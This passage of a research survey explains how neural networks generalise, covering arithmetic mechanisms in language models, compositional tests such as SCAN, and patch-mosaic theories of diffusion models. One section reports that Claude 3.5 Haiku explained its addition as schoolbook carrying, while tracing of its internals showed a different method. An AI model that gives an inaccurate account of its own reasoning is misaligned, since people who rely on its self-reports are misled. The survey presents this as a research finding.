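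The researchers then switched off all the neurons for one rule. Accuracy fell more on sums that the rule covered than on other sums. The average drop was 29%, from a starting accuracy of 95%, so most answers were still correct. They partly attributed this to the other rules that cover the same sum. Accuracy fell much further when they switched off neurons from several rules that applied to a particular sum than when they switched off the same number of neurons from rules that did not apply.

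The model's errors also fit the many-rules account. The sums it got wrong had more rules on average than the sums it got right, although Nikankin and colleagues had expected it to fail where too few rules applied. On the sums it got wrong, the rules gave slightly less total support to the right answer, because some neurons did not respond when they should have or barely raised that answer's score.

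The rules built up gradually in Pythia-6.9B, with no late jump like the one in modular addition. Its developers published copies of the model from different stages of training, and the rules were already the main source of correct answers in the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic.

### Numbers on a helix

Two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, look more orderly in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025), which studies sums of two numbers below 100. The models represented each number by a position along a line, which reflects its size, and by positions on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, like the thread of a screw.

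To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a model on one sum and saved its internal state for the first number. They then ran it on a different sum, inserted the saved state, and measured how much the score of the first sum's answer rose. In GPT-J, inserting the complete state raised the score by 8.34. A nine-term reconstruction from the helix alone raised it by 7.21, compared with 3.09 for a nine-term polynomial. Most of the information about a number that the model uses for addition is therefore in the helix.

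Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use a form of the Clock. They found a helix for each of the two inputs and, later in the computation, one for their sum, but they could not isolate the step that combines the input helices. They also say the models may use the Clock alongside other methods. On three of the five other tasks they tried, including multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than a general-purpose summary of the same size.

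The two accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds whenever the answer ends in 5 follows a partial rule, but its activity also repeats every ten numbers, so it fits on one of the circles. Nikankin and colleagues started with single neurons, while Kantamneni and Tegmark started with how the model encodes numbers. They disagree mainly about whether the pieces work together as one method. Without the missing step, the evidence for a single method is weaker here than in Nanda and colleagues' small network.

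### Two paths for 36 + 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model the company released in October 2024, calculated a single sum. They replaced the model's neurons with a larger set of easier-to-interpret units, called features, and traced which features led to the answer, 95.

The model calculated 36 + 59 along two paths at once. One path estimated the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path computed only the last digit, with a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leading to one for "ends in 5". Neither path alone gives the answer, but together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

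The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as people learn to do at school. But when they traced the answer 95 in this longer exchange, they found the same features as before and no step for carrying. Lindsey and colleagues explain that a model learns to describe arithmetic from explanations in its training text and learns to do it by a separate process, so the two need not match. The model in this experiment gave its explanation after the answer, and a model that writes out the carrying first may well use what it has written. The mismatch is still a reason for caution when researchers ask a model to state the rule behind an answer, as some do with abstract puzzles.

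### Where the partial rules carry over

The last-digit feature was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. Memorising strings such as "36+59=95" alone would not explain why the model uses this feature in a citation.

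*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) finds that neurons in three Llama models also follow partial rules, each covering a narrow set of numbers. These rules were largely the same whether a problem was written in symbols, words or computer code, though less so for division.

What transformers learn about arithmetic carries over less well to numbers outside the training range. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning* (2026) examines a small Llama model after extra training on arithmetic. At the point where the model gives its answer, a simple classifier could read off the last digits of the two inputs but hardly ever the last digit of their sum. The paper concludes that training on a limited range can produce an orderly code for numbers without a procedure that extends addition beyond that range. This evidence is suggestive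 rather than conclusive, because a simple classifier can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form.

An imperfect method is more likely to fail on problems with more steps. *Faith and Fate* (2023) tested transformers, including GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, on multiplication, logic puzzles and a dynamic programming problem, and derived how errors accumulate as the number of steps grows. If each step is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, a 100-step calculation is right only 37% of the time.

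Those models are now several generations old, and long chains of reasoning no longer fail so consistently. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) cites Google DeepMind's 2025 announcement that a version of its Gemini model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where solutions depend on many correct steps. That result doesn't show how the model adds two numbers when it answers immediately. But transformers can learn a reliable method for long addition. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained one to add multi-digit numbers. They report that they verified its whole algorithm, including rare cases, and know of no way it fails.

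### Whether a collection of partial rules is a shortcut

A partial rule differs from a shortcut such as recognising a cow by the grass behind it, because the correct answer must satisfy the rule. The sum of 36 and 59, for example, must end in 5 and be close to 92. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) defines a heuristic for comparing quantities as a cue that predicts the model's answer without fully implementing the correct rule. Several such cues can give an exact answer when combined. If one path in the model gives the last digit as 5 and another places the sum within four of 92, only 95 fits both.

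Whether the collection of rules is a shortcut depends on what people intended the model to learn. A model that gets every sum of two numbers below 100 right by combining partial rules has the intended solution in an unusual form if that was the whole task, but a shortcut if the task was to add any two whole numbers, because the rules fail on longer numbers. The small modular network avoids this problem only because its inputs are limited to 113 symbols. Most language models make mistakes even on numbers below 100. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests, GPT-J got 80.5% of these sums right and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%, with more errors on larger numbers.

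Lindsey and colleagues point out that many people, like the model, have memorised the one-digit addition table. Unlike the model's method, the schoolbook method applies this table and a carrying rule to one column after another, so it works for numbers of any length. It also requires separate digits, whereas the models in Nikankin and colleagues' study received a number such as 226 as one token. Nikankin and colleagues caution that models that read one digit at a time might work differently. None of these experiments tested people, who also estimate, round and make mistakes with long sums. They show that the models' method differs from the one taught in schools, which adults may not use when adding in their heads.

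A model can use a shortcut and a fuller procedure at the same time. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Part of the calculation went from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, and another part went straight from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the intermediate step affected the answer even though the direct association was present.

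### How far to trust what researchers find inside

Finding information in a network does not show that the network uses it, a problem that also arose in the hospital study. The evidence is much better when removing or replacing a component changes the answer. More than one description may still predict the same change, however, and in the study of quantity comparisons, the researchers say that their methods do not uniquely identify the mechanism.

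The results also depend on how researchers choose categories. Nikankin and colleagues looked for rules that people can recognise, and counted a neuron as following a rule if the overlap between the sums that activated it and the sums the rule covers exceeded 0.6. They acknowledge that this may impose human ideas on the model. Anthropic's method finds features without a list of rules, but people still have to name and group them. These features come from a substitute model that copies the original imperfectly and takes the attention patterns as given, so Lindsey and colleagues repeat the important tests on the original. They report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their published examples from the successes.

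A stricter test is to replace parts of a network with the formulas that are supposed to describe them. When Nanda and colleagues replaced most of the small network's neurons with their formulas, it kept its full accuracy. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark's formulas for the most important 1% of neurons gave about 75% of the real neurons' performance. Their account therefore explains much of how GPT-J does addition, but a substantial part remains unexplained.

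## New combinations of known words and image features

In the modular addition experiments, researchers withheld equations at random, so each number still appeared in many training examples. A held-out-combination test is stricter because researchers choose which combinations to withhold. They train a network on every part it will need, such as each word or colour, but only on some combinations of those parts, then test it on the remaining combinations. Researchers call success on such a test compositional generalisation.

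Much of the interest in these tests comes from a 1988 argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate it with the sentence "John saw Mary". Anyone who understands this sentence also understands "Mary saw John", and this property of human thought is called systematicity. A program that stores the sentence as a relation with two slots can swap the names, so by default it can process both sentences or neither. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that nothing about a neural network guarantees this.

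### Learning "jump" but not "jump twice"

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested the idea with SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands. A network has to translate each command into a sequence of actions, such as "walk twice" into WALK WALK and "jump left" into LTURN JUMP. The commands use only 13 words, and each command has exactly one correct translation. Lake and Baroni tried 180 variants of recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, and divided the commands in several ways.

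| Withheld from training | Best accuracy on the withheld commands |
|---|---|
| A random 20% of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that require more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| Combinations with the command "turn left" | 90.3% |
| Combinations with the command "jump" | 1.2% |

The training data for the "jump" test contained "jump" many times, but only on its own, while "walk", "run" and "look" appeared in every kind of combination. Interpreting "jump twice" requires only the meaning of "jump" and the pattern of "walk twice", but even the best network got almost all such commands wrong.

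The random test was much easier than its score suggests. Most SCAN commands join two shorter ones with "and" or "after". When Lake and Baroni trained a network on only 2% of the commands, every shorter command in the test had appeared in training, eight times on average. The network only had to join familiar halves, and it got about 54% right. When trained on 4% of the commands, it got about 93% right.

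"Turn left" was easier than "jump" because its action, LTURN, also occurs in the translations of other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks were trained on many longer sequences containing LTURN. JUMP appeared in training only as the translation of the single word "jump". In one network's internal representations, "run" was close to "look" and "walk", but "jump" was not close to any other command.

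*Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) argues that networks fail on SCAN because they memorise biases in the training set. For example, the rule that "jump" always appears alone fits every training example and would pass a test drawn from the same distribution, so this shortcut can be detected only by testing on the withheld combinations.

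Perhaps the networks failed because they had no evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. To test this, Lake and Baroni added some combinations with "jump" to the training set. With 8 of them, the best network got 38.3% of the remaining combinations right, with 16 it got 77.8%, and with 32 it got 88.4%. Lack of evidence was part of the problem, but the networks needed many more examples than someone who understood "twice" would need.

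Networks with high scores can also make odd mistakes. One network that did well on "turn left" translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left". *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) summarises a follow-up in which Lake, Baroni and a colleague withheld new arrangements of familiar words, such as "jump around right", from training. They found considerably more evidence of systematic generalisation, but still concluded that the networks did not learn compositionally.

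### Building the answer into the network

Changing a network's design can make it succeed completely on a test of held-out combinations that it previously failed. In *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, Mitchell and Bowers (2021) trained networks to copy five-digit binary numbers. The training set contained only even numbers, which end in 0, and the test set contained only odd numbers, which end in 1. People usually copy the odd numbers without difficulty.

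A standard network, in which every input connects to every output, got 12% of the odd numbers right. The last input had been 0 throughout training, so its connections kept their random starting values. A convolutional network got 100%, because it uses the same connections at every position and could apply what it had learned from the other digits to the last one. The assumption that all positions work alike was built in by the network's designers, not learned from the data. It is a legitimate inductive bias, and people seem to bring a similar one to the task.

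### Practice on 100,000 small languages

Lake and Baroni later tried to produce a suitable bias through training, using a method they call meta-learning for compositionality. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they gave a standard transformer 100,000 exercises, each based on a small, randomly generated language. Each language had four words for coloured circles and three for repeating or rearranging them.

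In one of these languages, "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. "Wif blicket dax" means green, red, green, because "blicket" puts the second colour between two copies of the first. "Kiki" swaps what is on either side of it, so "dax kiki lug" means blue, red. Someone who has worked out these rules can translate "wif blicket dax kiki lug" as blue, green, red, green.

Each exercise gave the network a single input containing some phrases with their translations and a new phrase to translate. Word meanings changed between exercises, so storing the meaning of a word such as "dax" in the parameters did not help. Training instead favoured parameters that let the network infer the meanings from the examples and combine them. The parameters stayed fixed after training.

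Lake and Baroni then compared the network with 25 people, using a language they had kept out of the training exercises. The participants saw 14 example phrases and translated 10 new ones, giving the intended answer 80.7% of the time. The network from the most systematic of ten training runs gave the intended answer 82.4% of the time when it sampled answers according to the probabilities it assigned them, and always did when it gave its most likely answer. The same type of transformer, trained in the usual way on the 14 examples alone, got none of the new phrases exactly right.

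The method also worked on the "jump" combinations in SCAN. An ordinary transformer got 99.27% of them wrong, so the problem was not limited to recurrent networks. Meta-learning reduced the error rate to 0.22%. To create the exercises, Lake and Baroni shuffled the meanings of verbs and directions, so that "walk" might mean JUMP in one exercise and LOOK in another. This broke the link between JUMP and one-word commands, which had misled the earlier networks. Meta-learning did not help with longer action sequences, where the error rate was 100%.

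People and the network also made some of the same mistakes, such as sometimes translating each word as a single circle, as if "blicket" were a colour. Such answers made up 24.4% of people's errors and 56.3% of the network's. This is weak evidence that the two work alike, because Lake and Baroni had trained the network to make these mistakes. In 20% of cases, the answer it had to learn came from a procedure that imitated human errors, and they chose that percentage to match people's accuracy.

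### Whether the exercises supplied the skill

Goodale and Mascarenhas object that the network was trained on the same task Lake and Baroni tested it on, while the human participants had no such practice. They prefer to call the method a kind of pretraining. Lake and Baroni themselves say that meta-learning alone will not let a standard network handle exercises unlike those it was trained on.

To test how far the skill extended, Goodale and Mascarenhas generated 100 new phrases in the language that Lake and Baroni had used with people. They tested a version of the network trained without the human-like errors. It always translated 51 phrases correctly, regardless of which words stood for which colours, and never translated 25 correctly. For the other 24, its success depended on that assignment, whereas a general rule for combining words would work the same way for any colour. For one phrase,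 accuracy was 62% when green was the colour that had appeared only on its own in the examples, but 16% when yellow was.

The network also failed on rules slightly outside the range it was trained on. Rules in training produced between two and eight circles. From a few examples, the network could learn to repeat a colour three times, but not nine times or just one time. Goodale and Mascarenhas also trained a new network without any rules that produced four circles, and it could not reliably learn to repeat something four times. They strongly suspect that people would do better, but they did not test anyone on the new items, so the size of any gap is unknown.

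Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, found a problem with the exercises that Lake and Baroni had set aside for checking the network during training. The exercises came from languages that could count as new merely because their words had different meanings. When Woydt and colleagues ignored such differences, 179 of the 200 exercises used a set of rules for repetition and rearrangement that already occurred in training. The comparison with people does not have this flaw, because Lake and Baroni excluded the language used in it from training under any assignment of words and colours.

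Part of the dispute is about what Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted explained. They accepted that a neural network could be made to behave systematically, and asked why no mind understands only one of two related sentences. Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine a language with four sentences. A list of all four would produce perfect behaviour but would not explain why every speaker knows all four and nobody knows only three. On this view, no test score can meet the challenge. The scores still matter for judging whether a network has learned a broad rule. Here they show a rule that covers many new combinations but has gaps and stops working near the limits of the network's training.

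### Withholding kinds of image

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied diffusion models, which create an image by gradually removing noise. They used pictures of a single circle or triangle on a blank background. Each shape was either large or small and either red or blue, giving eight classes. They specified the class to draw with a three-digit code, so the model did not have to interpret language.

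They describe the classes with a "concept graph", in which a line joins two classes that differ in exactly one feature. The distance between two classes is the number of features in which they differ. The model trained on large red circles, large red triangles, small red circles and large blue circles. Three of the withheld classes differed from the nearest training class in one feature. Small blue triangles differed from every training class in at least two.

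Okawa and colleagues had the model draw 50 images of each class after every pass through the training data, and trained classifiers to check the shape, size and colour. The model first learned to draw the classes it had seen. After about 20 passes it could draw the classes at distance one, and after about 40 it could draw small blue triangles, which combined three features it had never seen together. The order was similar when the researchers added background colour as a fourth feature. In an experiment with photographs of faces, the order held only partly, because the model learned one class at distance one earlier than expected.

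The choice of training classes mattered a great deal. In another experiment, the model again trained on four classes, but the only small shapes among them were blue triangles. When the researchers requested small circles, the model drew small triangles. It had linked the code for "small" to the triangular shape as well as the size, much as a classifier may link cows to grass. Further training on one of the missing classes did not fix this, and the model sometimes lost features it had already learned.

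### Why success can appear suddenly

A picture of a small blue triangle is correct only if its shape, size and colour are all correct. If these are independent, the chance of a correct picture is the product of the chances of getting each one right. When each is right half the time, only 12.5% of pictures are correct. At 80% the figure is 51%, and at 95% it is 86%.

Okawa and colleagues illustrate the effect on learning with a simple formula. Suppose a network has a probability *p* of learning a given part at each step and never forgets it. The chance that it still lacks the part after *t* steps is (1 − p)^t. The chance that it has learned all *n* parts is therefore

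P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n.

The table gives P for a 5% chance of learning each part per step.

| Steps | One part | Three parts | Ten parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 6% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 64% | 26% | 1% |
| 40 | 87% | 66% | 25% |
| 60 | 95% | 87% | 62% |
| 80 | 98% | 95% | 85% |

When a combination has ten parts, the network's success at the whole combination seems to improve very little during the first 20 steps, although the network has probably learned more than half of the parts by then. Success then rises quickly. Increasing the number of parts from one to ten only about doubles the time needed to reach a 90% probability of success, from 45 steps to 89.

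How sudden the change looks also depends on what researchers measure. Suppose a model gets shape and size right 98% of the time and its accuracy on colour rises from 5% to 95%. The average over the three features rises from 67% to 97%, while the share of fully correct pictures jumps from 5% to 91%. Okawa and colleagues consider the average misleading, because a small red triangle is not a partly correct answer to a request for a small blue one. But measuring each feature separately helps researchers see the improvement coming.

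The product accounts for only part of the jump in their experiment. With three features, the formula gives a fairly gradual curve. The model learned to change the colour much later than the other two features, and a late, rapid improvement in one feature would look sudden under either measure. Okawa and colleagues hypothesise that the same multiplication partly explains why large models sometimes acquire abilities abruptly, but they warn against applying results from their small model directly to large ones.

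### How much scale and coverage matter

There is little direct evidence on whether larger models are better at new combinations. *Compositional-ARC* (2025), which extends meta-learning for compositionality to spatial puzzles, says that large language models still struggle with systematic generalisation, based partly on the older results in *Faith and Fate*. Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that GPT-4, despite its vast training text, got only 58% on the task with invented words and coloured circles. Lake and Baroni's network, which was tiny for a language model at about 1.4 million parameters, did better after practising that one task. This suggests that suitable training can matter more than size, but the GPT-4 result dates from 2023 and does not show what current models can do.

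Current models may also benefit from reasoning before they answer, which these experiments did not test. Lake and Baroni's network had to answer immediately. Woydt and colleagues argue that a systematic learner needs to check a tentative rule against the examples and correct it, and they see important progress in language models trained to reason at length. To find out whether size itself helps, researchers would have to train models of several sizes on the same data and withhold the same combinations from each.

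A network does not need to see most combinations of features, provided that the training set separates the features from one another. Okawa and colleagues' model needed only four of the eight classes when each feature varied on its own, but failed with four classes in which "small" always came with "blue" and "triangle". Ten features with two values each give 1,024 combinations, but a set in which each feature varies once on its own has only 11. These studies did not show that 11 would be enough, and a model may also need a minimum number of examples of each combination. In Okawa and colleagues' tests, about ten large blue circles were enough for the model to start changing colours, while changing shapes required more. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, similarly found that the number of examples diffusion models need to learn artificial grammars grows far more slowly than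 the number of possible combinations.

In SCAN, the networks had seen "jump", "twice" and many similar verbs, but still needed dozens of examples combining "jump" with other words before they could handle new combinations. The share of combinations a network must see depends partly on its design and training method, so no single percentage applies to all tasks.

### Showing that a combination was absent

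All of these tests depend on knowing what was in the training data. This is easy to check for a model trained from scratch on 5,000 artificial pictures, but much harder for one trained on a large part of the web.

Okawa and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, could draw lizards in unusual colours, but when they requested pandas in unusual colours, it often changed the background or the lighting instead. They think the model had probably not seen pandas in different colours, but this is a guess about the training data. The training images may also have included lizards in the requested colours, and if so, the successful pictures are not evidence of compositional generalisation.

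Published tests can also end up in training data. Lake and Baroni put the SCAN commands and their translations online, so web pages collected since then to train a language model may include the answers. If they do, a high score on "jump twice" would be a sign of contamination rather than skill.

Researchers can ensure that test sentences were not in the training data by inventing words. In 2017, Lake and Baroni trained a small English–French translation network on the sentence "I am daxy", with an invented French equivalent, and tested it on eight new sentences such as "he is not daxy". It translated one correctly.

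A sentence containing an invented word is certain to be new to a model trained on the web, but the kind of task may be familiar. Ordinary text constantly introduces unfamiliar names and terms and then uses them in other sentences, which gives a language model practice similar to Lake and Baroni's exercises, a comparison Goodale and Mascarenhas also consider. A correct answer about "daxy" would therefore show that the model can use a new word in a familiar pattern, but not whether it could learn a pattern missing from its training data.

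## How diffusion models make pictures that are not in their training data

Okawa and colleagues' model could draw a small blue triangle because it had learned shape, size and colour as separate features. Photographs are not supplied with a list of their features, yet diffusion models trained on them also produce pictures unlike any in the training set. This is puzzling because a diffusion model that did its training task perfectly would reproduce only its training images.

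### Removing noise step by step

To make a training example, a program takes an image and mixes it with random noise:

x = √a · y + √(1 − a) · noise

Here y is the training image, written as a list of pixel values, and x is the noisy version. The number a sets the mix, from 1 (the clean image) to 0 (only noise). The network estimates the noise from x, and the loss is the squared error. Many combinations of image and noise could have produced the same x, so the best possible estimate is the average noise over all of them, weighted by the probability of each.

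The score of a noisy image is the direction in which a small change to its pixels raises its probability fastest (formally, the gradient of the log probability). It equals the average noise multiplied by −1/√(1 − a), so a network that has learned to estimate the noise has also learned the score.

To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and follows the score in small steps while lowering the noise level. In one common version, only the starting noise is random, so a given model always turns the same noise into the same picture. Researchers can therefore compare two models picture by picture by starting both from the same noise.

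### A perfect score leads back to the training set

Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, set out why a perfect score rules out new pictures, a result that earlier researchers had already established. A training set contains a finite number of images, N. At a given noise level, the noisy versions of each image y form a bell-shaped cloud around √a · y. The probability of a noisy image x is the average of these clouds:

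p(x) = (1/N) Σ G(x, y), where G(x, y) is proportional to exp(−‖x − √a · y‖² / 2(1 − a)).

The expression ‖x − √a · y‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the pixels. The score is the gradient of log p(x), and differentiating gives

score(x) = Σ W(y) · (√a · y − x) / (1 − a), where W(y) = G(x, y) / Σ G(x, y′).

Each term pulls the picture towards one training image. The weights W(y) add up to 1, and by Bayes' rule W(y) is the probability that x is a noisy version of y.

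The weights create a feedback loop: as the picture gets closer to one training image, that image's weight grows, which pulls the picture even closer. Lower noise strengthens the effect, because dividing by a smaller 1 − a makes the same difference in distance change the weights more.

Suppose the training set contains only two images, one all black (every pixel at −1) and one all white (every pixel at +1). If S is the sum of the pixel values in the current picture, the formula gives odds of white against black of exp(2√a · S / (1 − a)). For a picture slightly brighter than average, with S = 3, the odds are about 8 to 1 when a is 0.1 and about 4,800 to 1 when a is 0.5. From then on the black image has almost no influence, and the picture turns all white.

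With more training images, the process still ends at an exact copy of one of them. Any originality in a diffusion model's pictures must therefore come from errors in its score. Most possible errors would only produce bad pictures, so the theory has to explain why the model's errors often produce good ones.

### Locality and translation equivariance

Kamb and Ganguli found two properties of convolutional networks that prevent them from learning the perfect score. The first is locality, meaning that the output at each pixel depends only on a window of the image around it. The second is translation equivariance, meaning that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, because the network applies the same filters everywhere. Kamb and Ganguli then worked out the best score a network could learn under each constraint.

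With equivariance alone, the formula stays the same, but the training set now includes every shifted copy of every image, so the model can only produce training images shifted up, down or sideways.

With locality alone, each pixel i gets its own set of weights:

score at pixel i = Σ Wᵢ(y) · (√a · yᵢ − xᵢ) / (1 − a)

The weight Wᵢ(y) depends only on how well the window around pixel i matches the window at the same position in training image y. The feedback still operates, but separately in each part of the picture, so different parts can converge on different training images. A model trained on portraits could combine an eye from one with a mouth from another, but each would stay in its original position.

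With both constraints, the window around a pixel can match a training patch from any position, and the model can put that patch anywhere. Kamb and Ganguli call the result a patch mosaic.

| Constraint | Pictures the model can generate |
|---|---|
| None | Training images |
| Equivariance | Training images, shifted |
| Locality | Mosaics of training patches in their original positions |
| Both | Mosaics of training patches in any position |

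Kamb and Ganguli also proved that, if the process settles down, each pixel in the finished mosaic has exactly the value of the centre pixel of some training patch, and no other available patch matches the area around that pixel more closely. Neighbouring windows overlap, so patches have to fit together locally. This is combinational creativity in Boden's sense, except that the parts are small squares of pixels rather than ideas.

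### New pictures from one black and one white image

The black and white images show how much freedom locality gives. Suppose each window is 3 × 3 pixels and the edges of the image wrap around, so the left edge borders the right. Every training patch is then either all black or all white. S is now the sum over the nine pixels in a window, so some parts of the picture can turn black while others turn white. In a finished picture, every pixel is black or white and has the same colour as the majority of its 3 × 3 window.

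A single white pixel on a black background breaks this rule, because eight of the nine pixels in its window are black. A white line one pixel wide also breaks it, because the window around each of its pixels has three white pixels and six black ones. A stripe two pixels wide is allowed, because the window around each of its pixels has six white pixels. In an image 32 pixels wide, there are about 4.9 million permitted pictures made only of vertical stripes two or more pixels wide.

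As with the stars and moons, whether these pictures are a success or mostly errors depends on which rule people intended.

### Predicting individual pictures

Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory on two kinds of convolutional network, a small ResNet and a UNet, which processes the image at several scales and can combine information from all of it. They trained the networks on four collections: handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing (FashionMNIST), small photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR10) and faces (CelebA). They then compared the pictures that the theory and each network produced from the same starting noise, using 100 different samples of noise.

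They measured agreement by r², which shows how well the pixel values in one picture predict those in the other, where 1 is a perfect prediction. They also calculated r² for the perfect score, which returns training images. The table gives the medians for the ResNet, which the theory predicted best on all four collections.

| Training images | Patch-mosaic theory | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.94 | 0.61 |
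| FashionMNIST | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR10 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| CelebA | 0.96 | 0.47 |

The second column matters because two pictures can have a fairly high r² just by being light and dark in the same places. Quanta Magazine reported the results as an "average accuracy of 90%", but an r² of 0.90 does not mean that nine in ten pictures were identical.

The theory takes only the window size from the trained network. Kamb and Ganguli found that networks use a large window while the picture is mostly noise and shrink it as the picture becomes clearer, down to 3 × 3 pixels at the end. They set the theory's window to match at each step, and say they cannot yet predict these sizes. They used the same few sizes for all 100 starts, so the details of each picture came from the starting noise and the training patches.

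The theory also predicted what happened when Kamb and Ganguli altered the network. Convolutional networks usually surround an image with zeros, which reveal where the edges are. When they trained a ResNet on digits with wrapped edges instead, its pictures looked less like digits and more like textures. Adjusting the theory in the same way produced the same change. Its agreement with the network was lower than before, at 0.77, but still well above the 0.15 for the perfect score function.

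For the UNet trained on faces, the version with locality alone did better, at 0.90 compared with 0.85 for the version with both constraints. Eyes and mouths appear in much the same place in all the CelebA pictures, and a UNet can work out a pixel's position from the distant edges. This plausibly explains the result, but the researchers chose between the versions after seeing which one fitted. The figures above come from networks that took 150 steps, while the theory took 20. When the ResNet trained on CIFAR10 also took 20 steps, agreement fell from 0.95 to 0.90, and Kamb and Ganguli have no explanation for this.

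Here a formula replaces the whole network and still gives nearly the same individual pictures, whereas in the study of GPT-J's arithmetic, formulas replaced only a small share of the neurons. This result is unusually strong evidence about what rule a network follows, though only for small convolutional networks.

### Why extra limbs appear

People often recognise AI-generated pictures by hands with too many fingers or bodies with too many limbs. The networks trained on clothing made similar mistakes, such as trousers with three legs, tops with three arms and shoes with two toes. The theory produced the same mistakes when given the same starting noise.

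Kamb and Ganguli trace errors such as three-armed tops to the small windows late in generation, which were less than about five pixels wide during roughly the last third of the process. Whether a patch of noise at the edge of a garment becomes a sleeve then depends only on the pixels next to it. If two sleeves are already forming elsewhere, they are outside the window and can't affect the result. Each part of a three-armed top looks right up close, just as three stripes satisfy the rule for black and white pictures as well as two do.

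Many large image generators include attention, which lets distant parts of a picture affect each other directly, so small windows may not explain every extra finger in their pictures.

### Adding attention

Kamb and Ganguli also tested their theory on a UNet with attention layers that someone else had trained on CIFAR10, keeping the window sizes from their own ResNet. The theory leaves out attention but still predicted a good deal about the pictures, with a median r² of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for predictions from the perfect score.

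The network's pictures fell into three groups. Some were incoherent and closely resembled the theory's mosaic. Others showed a recognisable object but looked little like the mosaic. Those in the largest group were recognisable and also resembled the mosaic, which was less coherent. Often the network seemed to have cut an object out of the mosaic and smoothed the background behind it.

In *Origins of Creativity in Attention Based Diffusion Models*, Finn, Keller and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to a convolutional network with one attention layer at the end. In a simplified version that they could solve, each patch is drawn towards a similar patch in the training data and towards the patch in the current picture that it attends to most. The second pull should make distant parts of a picture consistent with each other.

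To test this, they created 2,048 images of 4 × 4 pixels, each divided into four quadrants. Each image grouped four colours into two fixed pairs, and every quadrant showed one of those pairs. One image might pair red with green and yellow with blue, while another might pair red with yellow. A network that processes each quadrant separately can learn which pairs exist, but can't make sure all four quadrants follow the same pairing.

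Without attention, 10.88% of the generated images were consistent, compared with 5.38% for randomly chosen pairs. Adding one attention layer raised the share of consistent images to 64.03%. The experiment supports the theory only loosely, because the solvable version of the theory assumes that patches in an image are independent, which is not true of these images. The network's attention was also more flexible than the kind in the theory.

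### Whether locality comes from the network or the images

As with texture in image classifiers, researchers disagree about whether locality comes from the network's design or its training data. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that it comes from the data. They studied the best possible linear denoiser, which estimates each clean pixel as a weighted sum of the noisy ones. It has no convolutional design, but its locality was similar to that of deep networks.

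In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models*, Lukoianov and colleagues trace this to correlations between pixels. In most photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so they help to estimate each other, and distant pixels add little. On specialised datasets, the pattern of useful pixels was drastically different. The researchers also measured how well various formulas predicted a UNet's output. The linear denoiser did better than earlier theories based on the perfect score. Kamb and Ganguli's formula, with windows calculated from the data, did best of the formulas they compared.

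*Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* (2025) likewise treats locality as a property of the data. Kamb and Ganguli's measurements fit this view fairly well, because their UNet could have used the whole image at every step but used smaller and smaller windows. The data seems to determine how much of the available window is worth using, but the network's design limits how large that window can be. Their ResNet could never use more than a 17 × 17 window, and on faces it produced less structured pictures than the UNet.

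The source of a model's originality depends partly on where locality comes from. If it comes from the images, a more flexible network trained on similar images might still produce mosaics, but if it comes only from convolution, the theory would be little help in explaining newer designs.

### Two networks, separate training images

Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on separate sets of images, with no image in both. When the sets were large enough, the networks produced nearly the same pictures from the same noise. They could not both have been copying their training images, so they must have learned something that the two sets shared.

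The similarity may come from more than a shared supply of patches, but the result does not show whether it does. Large collections of similar photographs contain many nearly identical small patches, so two mosaics made from different collections could also look alike. Researchers would need to look for structure larger than a patch to tell these explanations apart.

### Learning a grammar from the bottom up

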